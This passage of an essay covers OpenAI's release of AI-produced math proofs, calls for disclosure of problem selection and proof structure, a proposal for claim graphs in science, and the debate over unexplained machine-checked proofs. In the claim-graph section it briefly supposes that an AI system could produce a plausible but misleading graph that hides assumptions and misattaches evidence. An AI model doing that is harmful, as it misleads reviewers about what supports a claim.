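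OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, and reasoning summaries for ten of the 372 families. It did not publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times. AGMAI had also asked for repositories that no AI company controls, but OpenAI used its own on GitHub. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company is still exploring community-hosted alternatives.

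AGMAI also asks companies to explain how they chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. This information affects how far a reader should trust each unformalized proof. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of them correctly and produced a plausible but wrong proof for each of the rest, and the company's screening let through 2% of the wrong ones. The release would then contain 300 correct proofs and 74 wrong ones, so about one in five would be wrong. With 400 problems, the same 300 successes and the same screening, only two wrong proofs would get through. Andrew Sutherland, who wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, told Scientific American that he expects most of the released results to prove correct or repairable.

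### Claim graphs outside mathematics

In May 2026 the computer scientist Ma proposed the same remedy for science in general in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*. Ma (2026) argues that journals used to rely on the effort of writing a plausible paper as a rough filter. AI has removed most of that effort without making papers much easier to check. A prose paper also presents the author's argument in a single order, so each reviewer has to reconstruct which evidence supports which claim.

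Ma takes leanblueprint as a model. A research project would come with a graph whose nodes are claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and whose links have types such as "supports", "expands" and "contradicts". Readers would still read the paper for the narrative and would use the graph to check it.

Local checks establish less here, as Ma acknowledges, because scientific evidence does not prove a claim the way lemmas prove a theorem. Suppose a conclusion rests on a chain of ten inferences, each 95% likely to be right if the previous one is. A reviewer could reasonably accept each inference, but the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%, so the composition principle does not apply. The graph would still help a reader find every claim that relied on a retracted experiment. A claim with several independent lines of evidence might still be credible without one of them, unlike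 a theorem that loses its only proof.

The graph can't restore the old filter either. An AI system that writes a plausible paper can also write a plausible graph for it that omits assumptions and attaches evidence to claims it doesn't support. The proposal is worthwhile only if the graph makes such faults easier to find. To measure that, someone would have to give reviewers the same flawed papers with and without graphs.

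### Does a checked proof need to be readable?

Some people who work with Lean don't think a machine-generated proof needs a human explanation. LeanFrontier, an open library of machine-generated mathematics, judges contributions by their "mechanically checked properties, not by a human explanation" of the proof. A contributor may not use `sorry` or add axioms, and the proof must pass the kernel's check. The case for this policy is strong as far as truth is concerned. A kernel checks every inference more reliably than a referee does. Other proofs can also use the theorem at once, and waiting for an explanation would only delay them. Anyone who wants the structure can extract the dependencies from the code later.

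Many mathematicians think that unexplained proofs shift work onto everyone else. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them had a stranger emailed them, Infobae reports. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own area, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae. The list of abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages. Michael Douglas of Harvard was more enthusiastic, saying the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

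Most of these complaints are about prose manuscripts, so the defence of machine-checked proofs doesn't apply to them. More than half of OpenAI's main results had no formal proof, and the prose arguments for those results are not easy to follow. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That order would have been sensible, because it would have spared specialists from hunting for errors that the company's own model might find while formalizing the rest.

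The harder case is a result like Alpöge's, which is certainly valid for all practical purposes but arrived without an explanation. Mint reports that he said he was presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. A much shorter proof and several written guides appeared within two weeks without any rule requiring them, as LeanFrontier's supporters could point out, but the Riemann Hypothesis attracts more volunteers than most theorems do. Nobody is likely to spend two weeks reconstructing the argument for one of several hundred specialized results, and if its producer discards the AI system's plan, the explanation may never appear.

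Computational Complexity observes that authors have begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up in an explainable way. If the certificate gets all the credit, they have little reason to write the explanation. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October 2026 meeting of thirty-two mathematicians at Harvard, recommends moving away from valuing the first demonstration of a result most, especially when AI tools can produce the argument with little effort. It would count turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics as an important contribution, and would have later papers cite the most helpful account rather than the earliest.

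A reasonable policy is to accept a machine-checked theorem as true without an explanation, but not to treat it as finished work. The producer should still release the graph, because keeping it takes far less work than reconstructing it.

### Who should pay

Ma gives the basic argument for making the producer record a proof's structure. An author does this once, whereas each reader who needs the structure would otherwise have to reconstruct it. If writing the graph takes ten hours and saves each serious reader two, it saves time overall from the sixth reader onward. But the author saves none of that time, so most authors won't do the work unless a journal, registry or funder requires it.

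For AI companies the balance is even clearer. OpenAI estimated that the tokens it used to find solutions to its ten August problems would cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem, not counting the preparation of the manuscripts. If a good graph saved three experts five hours each, at $100 an hour, it would save $1,500 on a single result. The figures for the experts are invented, but they would have to be far too high to reverse the conclusion. A company can also generate the graph while the model is still working on the proof, when the information about what each step uses is available.

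The same rule would be unfair to a graduate student with a 60-page paper and no computing budget. Providing named lemmas, a fixed statement and exact references would take such an author a few days at most, whereas a complete formalization could take years. AGMAI's distinction is a fair way to divide the burden. An author who understands the proof can answer a referee's questions and expand a step on request, but a company whose staff don't understand it can't, so it should supply the structure in advance.

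People outside a company should judge whether its formal statements match what it advertised, even if the company can afford to do this itself, because it has an interest in finding that they do. AGMAI wants AI companies to help fund the human work of understanding their results, but wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide who receives the money. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences, though it gave no dates in its announcement. Workshops will help with the famous results. For other results, the same money might achieve more if it were used to pay specialists to read definitions and final statements, a few hours at a time, and to sign the status of each node they had read.
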